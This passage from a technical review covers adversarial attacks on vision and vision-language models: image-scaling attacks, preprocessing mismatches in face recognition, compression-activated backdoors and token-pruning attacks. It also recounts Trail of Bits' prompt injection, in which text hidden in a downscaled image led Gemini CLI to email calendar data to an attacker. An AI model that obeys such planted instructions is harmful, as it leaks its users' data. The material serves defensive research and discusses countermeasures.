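Ran and Zhao also tested whether images made to attack one model worked on the other. From OS-Atlas to UGround, the targeted attack succeeded on 3.37% of tasks and the untargeted attack on 17.01%. From UGround to OS-Atlas, the rates were 8.71% and 38.56%. A simpler attack, which only pushes the model's internal representation of the screenshot away from the original, transferred better from UGround to OS-Atlas, at 54.72%. An attack fitted closely to one model's output can therefore transfer less well, even when it is stronger on that model.

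An attacker targeting a commercial model usually knows neither the model nor the processing applied to uploaded images. The tests on Anthropic's Claude described earlier compare two attacks, so they don't show what share of perturbations survives an upload.

A success rate measured through a commercial system depends on whatever processing that system applies to the image, in addition to any compression the researchers applied before uploading it. The result may therefore not apply to another provider that resizes or compresses images differently, or to the same provider after it changes its software.

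Black-box attacks may also need budgets as large as 16/255. In one of the viewing tests described earlier, people noticed many of the changes at that budget.

### Mismatched processing in face recognition

A perturbation can fail because of how the image is processed, even if the attacker has the right model. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested this with attacks meant to protect privacy by stopping software from matching people's photos. A face-recognition system first finds the face with a detector, crops the photo around it and resizes the crop. A second model then turns the crop into a list of numbers, which the system compares with the lists for known faces.

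Croft and colleagues used the same recognition model, ArcFace, for the attack and the target system, but varied the detector and the resizing method. They attacked 3,000 photos of 300 people. The table gives the success rates of one attack, LowKey, with four of the seven detectors they tested.

| Detector used to compute the attack | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses MediaPipe | System uses Centerface |
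|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 95% | 94% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 95% | 92% |
| MediaPipe | 57% | 22% | 100% | 85% |
| Centerface | 58% | 22% | 84% | 100% |

A different detector crops the photo differently, which changes the perturbation's position and scale within the crop. Few attacks failed when the detectors drew similar boxes. For example, attacks computed with MTCNN succeeded at least 98% of the time against systems using YOLO or RetinaFace.

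The success rates also depend on the similarity threshold for counting two faces as a match, which Croft and colleagues set separately for each detector. LowKey images computed with MTCNN had an average similarity to the original of 0.39 under OpenCV and 0.56 under Dlib, so the perturbation had more effect under OpenCV. Yet the attack succeeded on only 66% of images under OpenCV and on 96% under Dlib.

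Even the same detector may crop the altered photo differently, because the perturbation can shift the box around the face. In the main tests, Croft and colleagues reused the box from the original photo. When they ran MTCNN again on the LowKey images, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by 94% on average, but the attack was weaker, with average similarity rising from −0.58 to −0.30.

Attackers can reduce this problem by averaging over several kinds of processing, as in expectation over transformation. When Croft and colleagues used nine random crops and resizings at each step, LowKey's success against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. But the size of the perturbations is uncertain. The paper lists maximum changes of 8 or 12, presumably out of 255, but its average PSNR of about 12.5 dB would mean typical changes of about 60.

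The resizing method usually made little difference. It did matter for an attack called the momentum iterative method when Croft and colleagues computed it through nearest-neighbour shrinking, which copies some pixels and ignores the rest. Under the other three resizing methods, the attacked photos had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals, so the attack had almost no effect.

A likely reason is that the gradient is zero at every pixel the software ignores. The attack then changes only the pixels the software copies, and other shrinking methods average those with unchanged neighbours. LowKey blurs the image while computing the attack, which spreads the gradient over more pixels. But the momentum attack did badly even against nearest-neighbour shrinking, with a similarity of 0.87, so this can't be the whole explanation.

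### Images that change when they shrink

Nearest-neighbour shrinking also lets an attacker choose the picture that the model receives. When software reduces an image this way from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side, it copies one pixel from each 4-by-4 square and ignores the other 15, so the attacker needs to change only the copied pixels.

Suppose every pixel in a square has a value of 200, and the attacker changes the copied one to 40. The reduced image gets a dark pixel of 40, but the square's average in the large image falls only to 190. A person who can't make out single pixels sees a slightly darker or grainier picture.

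Xiao and colleagues introduced image-scaling attacks in 2019. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes their example, a picture of sheep that becomes a picture of a wolf when software shrinks it.

In general, the attacker starts with a harmless image S and a hidden image T, and looks for the smallest change Δ for which

scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

According to *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), an attack succeeds only if the reduced image is close to T and the large image is indistinguishable from S.

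The formula doesn't include a classifier. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the size of the reduced image. Adversarial training therefore doesn't help, because a model that outputs "wolf" has correctly classified the reduced image.

#### Unequal weights

Bilinear and bicubic shrinking calculate each new pixel from several old ones, but they can still be vulnerable if they give some pixels much more weight than others. Bicubic shrinking typically uses a 4-by-4 square of pixels. When a common version shrinks each side of an image to a quarter of its length, the four central pixels in the square have a combined weight of about 1.41, and the 12 around them have a combined weight of about −0.41. Raising only the central four by 10 therefore raises the new pixel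 by about 14, although the average of the 16 pixels rises by only 2.5.

Some software avoids this by averaging over a wider area the more it shrinks the image. Two programs that both offer "bicubic" resizing may therefore respond very differently to the same attack.

#### Prevention and detection

In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) propose a defence that they say prevents every variant of the attack. They tested it against both attackers unaware of it and those who adapt to it. According to an announcement from their research institute, BIFOLD (*Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*), they identified a few scaling algorithms that withstand the attack and developed a way to reconstruct attacked images.

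The earlier example shows why both approaches can work. If the software averages all 16 pixels equally, changing one from 200 to 40 lowers the new pixel only to 190. To make the new pixel dark, the attacker would have to darken the whole square, which people could see. If the software must keep nearest-neighbour shrinking, it can first replace each pixel it will copy with the median of its neighbours. This restores the value of 200 unless the attacker has also changed many of the neighbours.

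*Decamouflage* (2020) argues that these remedies are incompatible with existing scaling algorithms and that reconstruction lowers image quality. It proposes detecting attacked images instead, for example by shrinking an image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. An ordinary photograph loses some detail, but the attacked picture of sheep becomes a picture of a wolf. Quiring, Müller and Rieck report that their own methods reliably detect attacks on a whole image, even from an adaptive attacker, and perform strongly when only small parts are altered.

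Some images may still appear to change content under equal averaging. *Resolution Attack* describes a way to generate pictures that show different things at different resolutions and mislead both people and classifiers. The picture seen at low resolution will survive averaging if it consists of coarse patterns.

### Hidden text in commercial systems

Trail of Bits used image scaling to hide written instructions in a picture. The text appears only after the system shrinks the image, and the model may then follow it as if the user had written it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system processes.

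The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to other apps through Zapier. It was set to approve every action without asking the user. After the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the hidden text caused the assistant to email data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker. The user could not see the reduced image.

The technique also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio and the AI service Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the reduced one. Trail of Bits showed that these attacks are possible but gave no success rates.

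The company also released Anamorpher, a tool that makes such pictures. For bicubic shrinking, it starts with an image that has large dark areas and brightens the pixels that have the most weight in the shrinking calculation. It uses least squares to find the changes that bring the shrunken image closest to the intended one. After shrinking, the background turns red, while the letters, which the tool left mostly unchanged, stay black.

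Trail of Bits recommends showing users exactly what the model receives and limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. It considers looking for the least vulnerable scaling algorithm a poor defence on its own. A resistant algorithm can stop hidden text from appearing when a picture is shrunk, but an attacker can also use small, visible text in a picture that the user doesn't examine closely. The company therefore considers requiring user confirmation before sensitive actions part of the strongest defence.

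A 2025 talk at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, extended the same work to audio and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

### Attacks activated by processing

A preview exposes a scaling attack because people can recognise the hidden picture or read the text. It would be less useful against the camouflaged attacks described earlier, in which scaling or JPEG compression activates a faint perturbation. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* combines one perturbation that attacks the classifier with another that conceals the first. Until processing activates the attack, the uploaded image looks like the original, and the classifier assigns it the same label and computes matching internal features.

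Software that looks for adversarial perturbations would therefore have to check the image after all processing, in the exact form the model receives.

Compression can also activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model during training. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, often a faint pattern. Since compression can erase faint triggers, *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* uses the compression itself as the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) instead uses a pattern of varying compression quality across the picture. These attacks require control over the model's training or its training data, so someone who can only upload an image cannot carry them out.

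### Discarding visual tokens

Researchers also use "compression" to mean reducing the number of visual tokens inside a vision-language model. Processing hundreds or thousands of these tokens is slow, so some systems rank them by importance and discard or merge the less important ones. This can remove all direct information about some regions of a picture, whereas JPEG reduces detail throughout.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, found that discarding tokens made models more sensitive even to random noise. When they gave a model a noisy image but made it keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean one, it regained most of the lost performance, so the main problem was that noise had changed the ranking of the tokens.

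Their attack exploits this by changing the regions the model ranks lowest until they outrank the important ones. They measure how much more of its clean performance an attacked model loses with compression than without it. This difference averaged 47.61 percentage points for their attack and 2.36 for ordinary attacks.

This attack needs full access to the model and the compression settings. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead assumed an attacker who has only the vision encoder, which turns the picture into tokens. Their attack reverses the encoder's ranking of tokens but tries to preserve the content of the important ones, so that the full model can still answer correctly. It uses a budget of 4/255.

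They tested it on the model LLaVA-1.5 with three sets of questions and four ways of discarding or merging tokens. The last column of the table counts questions that the model still answered correctly with all tokens but got wrong after token compression.

| Attack | Errors with all tokens | Errors only after token compression |
|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 45.95% | 5.49% |
| CAGE | 50.20% | 5.92% |
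| Zhang and colleagues | 3.32% | 3.24% |
| Li and colleagues | 6.92% | 20.35% |

VEAttack and CAGE score low in the last column partly because they already mislead the full model so often that fewer correct answers are left for compression to turn wrong. The low score for the attack by Zhang and colleagues seems to conflict with their own results, but they measured its effect differently and could fit each attack to known settings, whereas Li and colleagues reused one attacked image for every setting.

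The new attack became more effective as the model kept fewer tokens. Errors that occurred only after compression rose from 12.04% with 192 tokens to 28.78% with 32. A developer who tests a model with all its tokens and then deploys a compressed version would miss these errors.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the choice of tokens caused the errors. In cases where a different attack had made only the compressed model fail, they swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for discarded ones. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the errors, while swaps chosen using the right answer corrected 42.0%. These results are evidence about the cause, but the second method can't be used as a defence because a real system doesn't know the right answer.

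One practical defence ranks the tokens in four slightly shifted copies of the image and averages the rankings. With one compression method, this reduced errors that occurred only after compression from 18.22% to 3.39%. When the attacker optimised the perturbation for the same four copies, the rate was 12.70% with the defence and 17.04% without it. Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker took the defence into account, as happened with many of the image transformations in earlier sections.

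Discarding tokens can make a model more or less robust, depending on which tokens the system keeps. Li and colleagues cite other work in which discarding tokens improved robustness by removing misleading parts of the image.

### JPEG quality and benchmark rankings

Compression can change a model's answers even without an attack. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, compared nine vision-language models on questions from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. Each picture has two marked points, and the model must say which is closer to the camera. The researchers changed only the JPEG setting, using the default and qualities of 70, 80 and 90. They say people can hardly see differences in quality above 70.

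The models' rankings changed considerably between settings, but on MME, a benchmark that relies more on general knowledge, only one pair of models swapped places. Feng and colleagues suggest that small changes to pixels matter more for judging depth because it requires finer visual detail.

BLINK's depth task is also small. Its reported scores are all multiples of 1/85, which suggests 85 questions. Under the standard setup, the models ranked second to sixth scored between 75.29% and 77.65%, a difference of two answers. JPEG compression could therefore reorder them by changing very few answers, so the new ranking doesn't show that one model handles compression much better than another.

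The same problem can affect tests of attacks and defences. If one laboratory sends images as JPEGs and another uses a lossless format, a difference of a few percentage points between their results may come from the file format. Feng and colleagues recommend using the same JPEG quality throughout a benchmark of this kind or, ideally, a lossless format. They also advise reporting confidence intervals and treating models as tied when their intervals overlap substantially.
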